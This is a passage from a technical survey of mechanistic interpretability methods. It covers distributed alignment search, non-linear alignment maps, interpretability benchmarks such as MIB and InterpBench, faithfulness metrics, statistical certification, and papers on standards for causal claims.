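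Their proposed remedy adds a penalty to the training of DAS. For each swap, it collects natural states that already have the values the patched state should have, and averages them into a target $\bar h$. The penalty for a patched state $\hat h$ is

$$\tfrac12\,\|\hat h - \bar h\|^2 - \tfrac12\cos(\hat h, \bar h)$$

In a repeat of the Boundless DAS study of price ranges, a small penalty brought the patched states closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. In small artificial networks, training directions with only a version of the penalty reduced the distance from natural states from 0.032 to 0.007. IIA stayed above 99%, and the directions transferred better to new classes.

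The three-unit example shows a weakness in using an average as the target. The average of the two natural A states, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), activates none of the units, so the network answers B. A patched state can therefore match the target perfectly and still behave like neither of the states that were averaged. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that smaller shifts reduce the risk of hidden pathways without eliminating it, and they have no general way to distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones.

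### When a part has more effect than the whole

In the success case of Makelov and colleagues, patching one direction of the residual stream lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, but patching the whole state, which includes that direction, lowered it by only 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that this is common with learned directions and explain how it can happen.

Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source and base states, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output measure halfway between them. To first order, which means treating the later layers as linear over this range, patching the whole state changes the output by $w\cdot\Delta$. Patching along a unit direction $d$ changes it by $(w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta)$. For a full set of perpendicular directions $d_1, d_2, \dots$, these effects add up to that of the whole:

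$$\sum_j (w\cdot d_j)(d_j\cdot\Delta) = w\cdot\Delta$$

One part can exceed the whole only if the others, taken together, push the output back.

Suppose $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$. Patching the whole state has an effect of 1. Patching along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.21, and patching along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.21. The halfway patch changes the state by (0.85, 0.35), although the two inputs do not differ in the second coordinate. The extra effect comes from the artificial change in that coordinate, so it doesn't mean that the direction isolates the variable more cleanly.

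If all the input pairs share one readout direction, the largest possible effect of a single direction, relative to the whole, is

$$\frac12\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and the average change. On tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° at the last state before the output. The formula then gives about 3.3.

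Training pushes DAS towards this maximum because the usual loss, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable, even when the patched model already gives that answer a higher probability than it would on the source input. At the last state before the output, patching the whole state reproduces the total effect exactly. DAS with cross-entropy exceeded the total effect there in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, across 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters. On film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a single direction produced 2.98 times the total effect.

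Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the loss, replacing cross-entropy with the squared distance from each pair's total effect. With this loss and the same starting points, DAS ended a median of 3.0% away from the total effect.

Deeper inside the network, the total effect is the wrong target, because one position may carry only part of it. At the verb in layer 10, on the same film reviews, patching the whole state produced 0.09 of the total effect, while DAS produced 0.86. Freezing the later attention weights reduced the DAS effect to 0.09 as well, so nearly all the excess came from changing where later heads attended. In six small models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. Using the squared-error loss to match the total effect still left an excess, but using it to match the whole state's effect at the same site removed most of the excess.

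These results cast doubt on the ranking in CausalGym, a benchmark that scores methods by the size of their effects on 29 language tasks. DAS came first, with a median score two to three times that of patching the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code swapped the positions of the two inputs, which mattered on 19 tasks. After they corrected this, two simpler methods, linear probes and differences between class averages, rose to about the same score as patching the whole state, while DAS still scored higher. At the sites where DAS did best, patching the whole state had about as much effect as it did at its own best sites. DAS therefore had not found better sites, and its lead was an excess of the same kind.

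They propose a check for any learned effect:

1. Patch the whole state at the same site, both alone and together with one other region of the same layer. Use whichever shows the larger contribution from the site.
2. Divide the learned effect by this contribution. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective and do not count it as stronger evidence about the site.
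3. If the learned direction has a clear effect but the whole state does not, do not conclude that the network uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the patch with attention weights frozen. The whole check takes at most five patched runs for each test pair.

Adding a second region helps when parts of a network can perform the same function. In our two-head network, replacing head A's output in a clean run has no effect by itself, but replacing head B's as well produces the full effect. Testing pairs would still miss three interchangeable heads.

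The check also compares only the sizes of effects, so it can fail to flag a direction that produces the right effect through activations that don't normally occur. In the network that copies a number, patching along $h_1 + h_2$ changes the output from 1 to 5, as patching the whole hidden state does. The ratio is therefore 1, and we have to inspect the patched state to see that $h_2$, which is 0 on every input, is now 2.

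## Can almost any algorithm be matched to a network?

DAS can find directions that change the answer through normally inactive parts of a network, even though it can only rotate a state before swapping coordinates. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation, and a network might store a variable in a form that no rotation can isolate. Sutter and colleagues therefore allowed the alignment map to be any invertible function. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, every algorithm for a task then matches every network that solves it, with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%.

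### Five assumptions and a lookup table

The theorem covers swaps whose inserted values come from runs on real inputs, including runs that are themselves patched. It makes five assumptions:

1. We could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended. This holds for text and for digital images.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same state.
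3. Every answer is reachable from every layer. For each answer, some state at that layer would make the rest of the network give it.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption, which may look the least likely, holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained MLP and found no two that produced the same state. The third assumption can fail because some language models have tokens they can never output, but such tokens seem to be rare.

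The proof relies on the network having far more possible states than inputs. A single real number can take a different value for each state the network reaches, so the map can re-encode these states to make every coordinate identify the whole state by itself. In the hierarchical equality task, the coordinate for the left equality would encode all four objects, which is more than enough to determine whether the first two match.

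Suppose we now replace this coordinate in the base A, A, B, C with its value from the source D, E, F, F. The result combines a code for the source with codes for the base. No ordinary run produces this combination, so the map can translate it back into any state not already in use. The algorithm predicts "true" for this swap, and by the third assumption, the rest of the network outputs "true" from some state. Small changes to that state don't change the output, so infinitely many states would work, and we choose an unused one for this combination. We do the same for every other swap, then repeat the procedure at each later layer that holds a variable.

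In effect, the map is a lookup table containing the algorithm's answer to every swap, and the network only converts the chosen state into that answer. If some ordinary input also gives that answer, the chosen state can be arbitrarily close to an ordinary state. Checking that patched states look normal would therefore not reveal the problem.

### What flexible maps find in practice

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues tested whether one could be found, using three kinds of map. The simplest leaves the state unchanged, so they search for groups of whole neurons. The second multiplies the state by an orthogonal matrix, as DAS does. The third is a reversible network, a neural network whose layers can all be undone exactly, so it can translate a patched state back.

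They first used a three-layer MLP trained on hierarchical equality. With the orthogonal map, the IIA for the two equalities fell sharply in the third layer, much as it had fallen with depth in the original DAS study. With a ten-layer reversible network as the map, the IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer helped show where the network stores the equalities. The most complex maps also reached an IIA of over 80% on an MLP with random weights.

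A further experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. For three equalities $L$, $M$ and $R$, the formulas

$$(L \text{ and } M) \text{ or } (M \text{ and } R) \qquad\text{and}\qquad M \text{ and } (L \text{ or } R)$$

always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps. Sutter and colleagues used interchange intervention training to make a network follow one formula, then searched its second layer for both. When they had trained in the first formula, the orthogonal map matched it perfectly and scored about 0.75 for the second. When they had trained in the second, the score for the first was about 0.65. With the reversible map, both formulas had nearly perfect scores in both networks. The flexible map had hidden a real difference that the orthogonal map could detect.

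For one hypothesis, the identity of the first object in hierarchical equality, IIA stayed near 50% with all three maps. The reversible map exceeded 99% on its training data when it had only 1,000 swaps to fit, but it could not get above 55% when it had 1.28 million. States with the same two equalities were very close together, so separating them by object probably required a more complex map.

Sutter and colleagues also tested four Pythia language models, with 31 to 410 million parameters, on the IOI task. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names follow the order ABAB or ABBA, and picks the name accordingly. Only the two larger models learn the task, but the reversible map reached perfect IIA on randomly initialised models of all four sizes.

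This goes beyond the theorem, since an untrained model doesn't solve the task. It is possible because IIA measures only patched runs. When the base and source differ, the map can supply the correct answer even if the model would not give it on its own.

In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer reversible map was nearly perfect at every stage of training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later. The orthogonal map came close only in the fully trained model, and its IIA rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy. The result for untrained models also depended on the names in the test:

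| Pythia 410M | Same names in training and test | New names in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, reversible map | perfect | no match found |
| Trained, reversible map | perfect | perfect |
| Trained, orthogonal map | nearly perfect | reasonably high |

### Are variables stored linearly?

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores in another form, but if they allow any map, even a perfect match shows almost nothing about how the network works. For maps between these extremes, researchers have no agreed way to decide how much added complexity a gain in IIA justifies.

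Linearity is thus a plausible hypothesis about networks as well as a convenience. Attention heads and MLPs begin by multiplying a state by a matrix, so they can easily use a variable that has its own set of directions. The orthogonal map's IIA also closely tracked Pythia's accuracy, as we would expect if the model stored the variable linearly. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. They add that the linear map's IIA sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so the map may have learned part of the task too.

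The clearest counterexample comes from small recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat sequences of symbols, as Geiger, Harding and Icard explain in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). Each symbol has its own direction, and the length of the vector along that direction encodes the symbol's position. If the lengths for the first two positions were 1 and 0.1, the network would store two short sequences as

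$$\text{``a b''} \to e_a + 0.1\,e_b \qquad\qquad \text{``a a''} \to 1.1\,e_a$$

where $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the directions for the two symbols. Both positions use the same directions, so no rotation can give the first position its own coordinates, and DAS couldn't swap the first symbol alone.

The evidence for non-linear storage is weaker in large language models. Sutter and colleagues cite a circle that represents weekdays and a helix that represents numbers, but a rotation can isolate the subspace containing such a shape, and DAS can then swap the whole subspace. In a model trained on the board game Othello, researchers first reported a non-linear code for the board, but later work found a linear one. Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly. This supports linearity only weakly, because most searches have used linear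 tools.

### An older argument about probes

A similar dispute arose over probing classifiers, which predict a property from a network's internal states. A simple probe may miss information that is present, while a complex one may memorise the labels or compute the property on its own. Researchers proposed remedies such as controlling for how much a probe can memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and measuring how compactly the labels can be described using the probe. According to Sutter and colleagues, researchers never settled the dispute.

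Interventions that use a learned alignment map have the same problem as probes. The map is also a trained function of the state, and it has even more freedom than a probe because it also determines which state is put back. As with probes, an IIA is more informative if the researcher also reports the simplest map that achieves it and how well the same kind of map does on an untrained network. These checks matter for linear maps too, since DAS scored above chance on random networks with very large hidden layers.

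### Can new data tell a good match from a bad one?

Sutter and colleagues describe their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, which suggests testing maps on new data. The choice of new data matters. In their IOI experiments, untrained models passed the main test, which used new sentences but familiar names, and failed only when the names were also new.

Testing on new names or objects may not be enough, however. The objects in the hierarchical equality task are random vectors, so almost every object in the test set was new, yet a flexible map still scored over 80% on an untrained MLP. The map probably learned to compare objects instead of memorising them. New examples of the same kind can reveal that a map has memorised its training examples, but not that it has learned the algorithm itself. To detect a map that has learned the algorithm, researchers could change the task in ways that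 the map's training did not cover, or compare the score with one from an untrained network.

Geiger and colleagues make generalisation central to a broader reply, which connects the theorem by Sutter and colleagues to an old argument in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle had argued that on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. David Chalmers answered that the system must have parts whose causal relations match those of the computation. The matches in the theorem meet that requirement, but implementation is still trivial, so another condition has to rule out the unwanted ones.

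Geiger and colleagues define implementation relative to a set of permitted maps. One of their examples is a circuit that solves hierarchical equality with two intermediate variables, the left equality $L$ and the final answer $Y$, which it computes directly from all four objects. No part of the circuit stores the right equality, but we can recover it as

$$R = (L = Y)$$

For the input A, A, B, C, $L$ is true and $Y$ is false, so $R$ is false. To change $L$ to false while keeping $R$ false, we also have to change $Y$ to true, which means writing the new answer into the circuit ourselves. Every such intervention has the effect that the usual algorithm predicts, even though the circuit never checks the right pair separately.

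They accept this as implementation in a minimal sense, because the map lets someone control the circuit in the algorithm's terms. On this view, the theorem by Sutter and colleagues describes how to control a network as if it ran any algorithm we like. But a true claim of implementation can still be a poor explanation, because we usually want to know what a system will do with inputs nobody has tried, or after further training.

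Suppose a child has solved hierarchical equality with shapes and faces, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child solves the task by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, we can predict success with arrows too. A map built to fit shapes and faces doesn't justify that prediction. Geiger and colleagues cite a study in which Huang and colleagues used linear maps to locate variables and could then better predict how well models would do on altered tasks, such as judging a price range in another currency.

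This account explains well why some matches are worth more than others, but it doesn't determine which maps a researcher should allow. It does make part of that question empirical, because we can compare two kinds of map by how well they predict behaviour in new conditions. Geiger and colleagues expect the answer to differ between kinds of system and task, and they think it will require knowing more about how a system learns.

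### Several explanations for one network

Restricting the maps doesn't guarantee a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small MLPs on simple Boolean functions so they could list every candidate explanation. They found that different circuits reproduced the same behaviour and that one circuit had several interpretations. Several algorithms also aligned with the same network, and one algorithm aligned with different subspaces.

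In our two-head toy network, for example, three circuits reproduce the network's behaviour: head A alone, head B alone, and both together. The one-variable algorithm can also be aligned with the token's vector, the pair of heads or the final output, since all three carry $x$.

A single component can be ambiguous as well. Suppose a network computes "exactly one of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is true" from two hidden units, one for "$x_1$ or $x_2$" and one for "$x_1$ and $x_2$". The output unit might compute "the 'or' unit is true and the 'and' unit is false" or "the two hidden units differ". These rules disagree only when the "or" unit is false and the "and" unit is true, which no input can produce. We could patch in that combination to see which rule the output unit follows, but the result would describe its behaviour in a state that never normally occurs.

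Some of these explanations are compatible, like the toy network's one-variable and two-variable algorithms, which differ only in their level of detail. Having several such descriptions is no more of a problem than having maps of a city at different scales.

Other explanations conflict, like the two formulas for $L$, $M$ and $R$. If both pass the tests so far, a researcher can look for an intervention for which they predict different results. If they predict the same result for every intervention the researcher considers legitimate, the researcher can't use the chosen method to decide between them, and preferring the simpler one requires a further assumption.

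The results of Méloux and colleagues therefore count against concluding that a network runs a particular algorithm just because that algorithm passed a test. They don't show that explanation is impossible, because a hypothesis can still fail a test, and one that passes can still make useful predictions. The experiments also used tiny networks, so we can't infer from them how many explanations a language model would have. Larger networks have many more possible circuits, but a demanding task may rule out more of them.

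### Comparing implementations across networks

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks share an interpretation without specifying what it is, so they don't have to choose a single explanation. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This definition compares whole families of networks, so it doesn't matter that one network can fit several descriptions.

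Nobody can list every network in such a family, so their method, Congruity, samples some. It alters components outside a network's circuit, which should leave the interpretation unchanged, to create variants of each network. It then measures how well a linear map can turn one network's states into another's. If two networks share an interpretation, a network's own variants should be closer to it than the other network is only about half the time. If this happens in a proportion $p$ of comparisons, the score is

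$$1 - |2p - 1|$$

The score is 1 when $p$ is one half and 0 when a network's own variants are always closer.

Sun and Toneva tested the method on transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. Networks with the same solution had high scores. Scores averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

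On the IOI task, they compared GPT-2 and Pythia models, for which earlier studies had reported two different circuits. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected, and the reason is unclear. If the method is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply the result to a larger one with the same interpretation.

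The method still needs a circuit for each network to identify which components it can alter. It also measures similarity with linear maps, so it still assumes linearity, though in a different form. Intermediate scores are hard to interpret. GPT-2's general next-word prediction scored 0.48 against its ability to name parts of speech, and it isn't obvious what a partly shared interpretation would be. Sun and Toneva prove that similar states imply similar interpretations, but the guarantee weakens when an interpretation is so abstract that very different networks can implement it.

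### When learned blocks keep their meaning

Two networks, or two training runs of a sparse autoencoder, may also encode the same concept in different coordinates. Under certain assumptions, some methods provably recover a concept's whole block of coordinates but leave the coordinates inside the block undetermined. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, asked whether an intervention on such a block keeps its meaning despite this ambiguity.

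The theorem applies to exact abstractions in which each high-level variable has its own block of coordinates. It shows that the only changes of coordinates that preserve every such abstraction are invertible changes within each block, linear or not, followed by any reordering of the coordinates, as long as the researcher keeps track of where each block went.

A change that mixes blocks shows what can go wrong. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be 0 or 1, each in its own block, and define

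$$Y_1 = X_1 \oplus X_2, \qquad Y_2 = X_2$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 otherwise. In the old coordinates, setting $X_1$ to 0 just means writing a 0. In the new ones, it means copying the current value of $Y_2$ into $Y_1$, so the intervention depends on the state it is supposed to change. The circuit with only the left equality and the final answer has the same structure, which helps to explain why it seems a poor match for the usual algorithm.

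The theorem also shows that we can limit the trick behind the lookup table by fixing the blocks in advance and always swapping whole blocks. A change of coordinates inside a block, even a complicated non-linear one, then makes no difference to the patched state, so it can't raise the IIA. The map that Sutter and colleagues construct succeeds by putting information about the entire state into every coordinate. Fixed blocks would rule this out because the map could no longer mix arbitrary parts of the state.

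Zaghw and colleagues tried the idea on artificial data with two known concepts, using small autoencoders designed to match how they had generated the data. Four of the ten additional autoencoders reconstructed the data well enough to use. When the researchers edited a concept in a reference model and transferred the edit to these four, the normalised squared error was at most 0.012, compared with about 0.007 in the reference model. Zaghw and colleagues haven't yet tested this on a language model, where researchers would first have to find the blocks without using the algorithm they want to test.

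## What the methods can be checked against

Researchers who search a language model for a circuit, a variable or a block of coordinates have no known right answer to check their findings against, because training sets the weights and nobody writes down the resulting computation. The closest thing to a known answer is the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, which researchers worked out by hand, but later experiments have complicated even that account.

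Standard methods can fail even on a system that people fully understand. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) describes how Jonas and Kording applied the usual tools of neuroscience to a microprocessor in 2017 and failed to recover its high-level organisation. Researchers have therefore looked for test cases with known answers, and for fairer ways to compare methods when the answer is unknown.

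### Networks built from a known program

Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer without training. One such program ranks the tokens in a list by counting how many others are smaller than each one. For the input 7, 2, 5 it returns 2, 0, 1. Tracr gives each variable of the program its own directions in the residual stream, at right angles to the others, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Researchers therefore know what each component computes, and can check whether a search algorithm such as ACDC finds the right components.

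This layout makes compiled networks unusually easy to analyse. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction (the gap between the noising and denoising effects) in 129 Tracr programs. In 99 programs, it was below 0.00001 for every component and pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was still zero in nearly half the cases where patching changed the output.

An interaction can arise only if some operation combines the patched variable with another that also differs between the two inputs. Suppose a program returns 1 if a count $u$ is larger than a count $v$, and 0 otherwise. The clean input gives $u = 3$ and $v = 2$, and the corrupted input $u = 1$ and $v = 4$. Noising $u$ changes the answer from 1 to 0, because 1 is not larger than 2. Denoising $u$ has no effect, because 3 is not larger than 4. Few of the compiled programs contain such a step, so a method that scores one component at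 a time can do well on them and still miss backup heads in a trained model.

The 129 programs come from InterpBench, a collection by Gupta and colleagues (2024) that also includes trained networks. They trained these networks with a stricter form of interchange intervention training, which also keeps components outside the known circuit from affecting the output. The resulting weights are less artificial than compiled ones, but ordinary training doesn't push a model towards such a clean division between parts that matter and parts that don't.

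### Shared benchmarks

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) fixes the tasks, corrupted inputs and scoring so that methods can be compared on ordinary models. It uses four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. Final scores come from a private test set, which for IOI contains names missing from the public data.

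One part of the benchmark scores circuits by their faithfulness:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's logit difference. Larger circuits usually find this easier, so Mueller and colleagues test each method at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and estimate the average distance from 1:

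$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\,dk$$

where $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a proportion $k$ of the edges. The best possible value is 0. (A second measure averages $f$ itself, for researchers who only want components that help with the task.)

Another test uses a small network trained to follow a known circuit for indirect object identification (IOI). Because the circuit is known, researchers can measure directly how often a method ranks a true edge above a false one. Random ranking would do this about half the time.

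| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen 2.5 | IOI, Llama 3.1 | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | *lower is better* | *lower is better* | *lower is better* | *higher is better* |
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| The same, with integrated gradients between inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
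| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

Attribution patching with integrated gradients did best overall. Information flow routes, which traces a single run without changing anything, did worse than random edges on IOI in both Llama and Gemma. This fits earlier evidence that tracing alone is a poor guide to what the output depends on. But the comparison favours patching, because the benchmark ablates edges by replacing their values with values from corrupted inputs, and the leading methods use those same values to choose their edges. On the network with a known circuit, information flow routes tied with the best overall method.

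The result for exact patching is harder to explain, because attribution patching ranked the edges of the known circuit far better even though it only approximates the effects that exact patching measures. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run exact patching on too few examples, or that the effects of single edges poorly predict the effect of ablating many edges together.

The other part of the benchmark scores methods for finding variables by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). The table gives results for Llama as percentages, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The first two variables are from the easier science questions and the third is from addition.

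| Method | Answer letter | Position of the answer | Carried digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 88 (99) | 74 (84) | 54 (65) |
| Selected neurons | 85 (100) | 69 (82) | 47 (58) |
| Selected principal components | 84 (100) | 72 (83) | 37 (56) |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 74 (94) | 55 (67) | 38 (55) |

DAS had the highest average scores, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons. The low scores for the carried digit are hard to interpret because the benchmark has no answer key. DAS may have failed to find the digit, or Llama may add numbers without carrying.

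A competition built on the benchmark later in 2025 brought large improvements in finding variables, which *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) attributes to methods that use non-linear functions. This could mean that the models store some variables non-linearly. But Sutter and colleagues found that flexible non-linear maps can also score highly on untrained models, so these methods need to be tested on untrained models too.

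Two older benchmarks are narrower. CausalGym ranks methods by the size of their effects on language tasks, which favors DAS. RAVEL measures how cleanly an intervention isolates one attribute. For example, changing the continent that a model associates with a city should not change the city's language. Méloux and colleagues object that a method can have such desirable properties and still recover the wrong causal structure.

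### Why faithfulness scores vary

Faithfulness is the most common score for a circuit, but it depends on more than the circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues, citing Miller and colleagues (2024) and Méloux and colleagues (2026), report that it varies widely across ablation methods, prompts and data samples.

Under this formula, a circuit's faithfulness depends on the ablation method. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 and the circuit alone has 3. If ablating everything lowers the logit difference to 0, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.75. If a gentler ablation lowers it only to 2, the faithfulness is 0.5, assuming the circuit's own logit difference stays at 3. In practice, that would change too.

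The ablation used in the search also affects which circuit a researcher finds. On IOI in GPT-2 small, attribution patching had an average distance of 0.03 when it chose edges using corrupted inputs and 0.29 when it used average values, with both sets of circuits scored the same way.

Faithfulness, like any patching result, depends on the corrupted prompt. As Mueller and colleagues point out, if that prompt replaces a name in an IOI sentence with a random one, the circuit only has to account for why the model prefers the right name to a random name, not why it prefers "Mary" to "John".

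Vaidyanathan and colleagues also mention earlier studies' findings that enlarging a circuit doesn't always improve its score, and that a circuit can score badly even if it overlaps heavily with the known one. A faithfulness score of 87% therefore means little unless the researcher says what replaced the rest of the model and which prompts they used.

### Simulated systems with known explanations

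Metrics can be tested on systems whose correct explanation is undisputed. In July 2026, Méloux and colleagues did this with ten systems, including simulated gas particles described by the gas laws, a population of predators and prey, a logic circuit, a MOS 6502 processor and a transformer compiled with Tracr. They built an alignment map by hand for each system, then broke the explanation in controlled ways. A good metric should give the correct explanation a low error and the broken version a clearly higher one.

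More than thirty metrics were tested. Scores based on matching outputs, on correlations or on the information that a state contains did not reliably distinguish correct explanations from broken ones. Causal abstraction metrics did best overall, but they differed on six harder tests, in which the broken explanation either matched all ordinary behaviour or failed only under particular interventions. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) detected two of the six faults.

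IIA checks only the final output, so it can miss an error in an intermediate variable. It also leaves alone the parts of the system that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Méloux and colleagues propose a new metric, the causal abstraction error, that covers both. In the notation used earlier to define abstraction, it is

$$\text{CAE} = \mathbb E_{\mathbf i}\Big[D\big(\mathcal H_{\omega(\mathbf i)},\ \tau(\mathcal L_{\mathbf i})\big)\Big]$$

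where $D$ measures the gap between the state that the high-level model predicts and the translated state of the system, averaged over many interventions $\mathbf i$. Some of these interventions put random values into the supposedly irrelevant parts. The metric detected all six faults, and four of them without the random values.

The random values again raise the question of whether to count states that don't occur in ordinary runs. In the small network by Makelov and colleagues that copies a number, the second hidden unit is 0 on every input, but a nonzero value would affect the output. An explanation that leaves out this unit predicts every ordinary run correctly, yet the new metric would count it as wrong. That is reasonable only if the explanation is supposed to cover every state the network could be put into, rather than just what the network does in ordinary runs.

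About 30 interventions were enough to detect most faults, but rare errors took more. In the ranking program, Méloux and colleagues tested an explanation that was wrong only when the first token was the smallest. The number of interventions needed grew in proportion to the list's length $\ell$, as expected for an error that affects one list in $\ell$. An explanation that fails on one input in 10,000 would thus take tens of thousands of interventions to catch.

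All ten alignment maps were known in advance, and the only transformer was a compiled one. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a map can be made complicated enough to pass the metric, so the metric doesn't solve the problem Sutter and colleagues raised.

### What statistical certification guarantees

Any score from a sample of prompts is uncertain, and researchers often make this worse by checking the result as they go and stopping when it looks good. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if they fix the sample size beforehand. Asiaee replaces it with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that they all contain the true average. Researchers can then check the result as often as they like and stop at any time without making the intervals invalid.

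For a score between 0 and 1, the simplest version puts the true average within

$$\pm\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

of the observed one, where $n$ is the number of tests so far and $\delta$ is the allowed risk of error, here 0.05. After 2,000 tests the margin is 0.070. The corresponding interval for a sample size fixed in advance would have a margin of 0.030, so the freedom to keep checking more than doubles the uncertainty. A second version narrows the interval when the scores vary little. On IOI in GPT-2 small, its margin after 2,000 tests was about 0.005.

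The method also lets researchers search for failures without biasing the average. If they sample a type of intervention three times as often as planned, each result of that type gets a third of the weight. Someone who tests many circuits and reports the best one needs a further correction.

The guarantee applies to one score on one population of inputs and interventions, so two sound estimates can differ if the interventions differ. Asiaee compressed a layer of a digit-recognition network from 512 units to 256 and swapped units at random between runs. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best compressed network agreed with the original 99.0% of the time. At 50%, agreement fell to 68.9%.

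A precise estimate may also fail to distinguish between explanations. On IOI, restoring a 13-head circuit recovered 97.2% of the clean behaviour, while restoring only three name movers recovered 96.4%. We would expect this from denoising such late heads. Asiaee describes the method as solving the estimation problem, but not the question of whether the explanation captures the right causal structure.

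### Stating assumptions and limiting claims

That second problem, which economists and statisticians call identification, concerns the assumptions under which a measurement supports a causal claim. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers should list these assumptions. For the IOI circuit, the list would include that the circuit covers every pathway for the task, that patching doesn't activate dormant pathways, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour of interest. Lin and Liu also ask authors to name their strategy for identifying the cause, say in the abstract whether the claim is causal, test or stress at least one assumption, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed.

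Lin and Liu support this with two audits. In the first, one person read ten deliberately chosen, well-known papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without distinguishing the two, three did so partially, and two distinguished them. In the second audit, two people coded 30 papers. They found no section on identification assumptions and judged that 19 to 26 of the papers substituted a score for an argument, depending on how disagreements were settled.

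The second audit is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have seen any section in the body of a paper. They also agreed poorly on whether a paper had at least partially disclosed its assumptions (Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in a different paper also titled *Position*, ask authors to match each claim to one of three levels of evidence. For a model that refuses harmful requests, a probe that predicts refusal from an internal state shows an association. If replacing the state changes how often the model refuses, that is evidence from an intervention. A counterfactual claim is about a particular case, for instance that the model would have refused this prompt if the state had been different.

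They applied this scheme to 186 claims from 50 papers. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 did the main annotation under human oversight, and the researchers compared its labels with those of other language models. Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 86 matched their evidence, 76 were worded one level too strongly and 23 two levels too strongly. A typical overstatement is to patch some heads and then describe "the circuit", which implies that there is only one.

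The share of overstated claims, 53.5%, depends on how one reads ordinary words. The scheme treats "encodes" as counterfactual even where it may only mean "can be decoded from", and it ignores hedges such as "may". Under a more lenient reading, the share falls to 47.0%. The top level also combines two problems. Researchers can often test directly what would have happened in a particular run by rerunning the same prompt with one state changed, but that experiment can't show that a circuit is the only one. Joshi and colleagues say that the figure is about wording and does not show that the findings are unreliable.

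Researchers are still proposing common standards for evaluating mechanistic claims. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a framework with five dimensions, but they list evaluation among the field's open problems.

### Complete accounts or useful tools

Some laboratories have responded by changing their goals. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems where it could measure progress directly.

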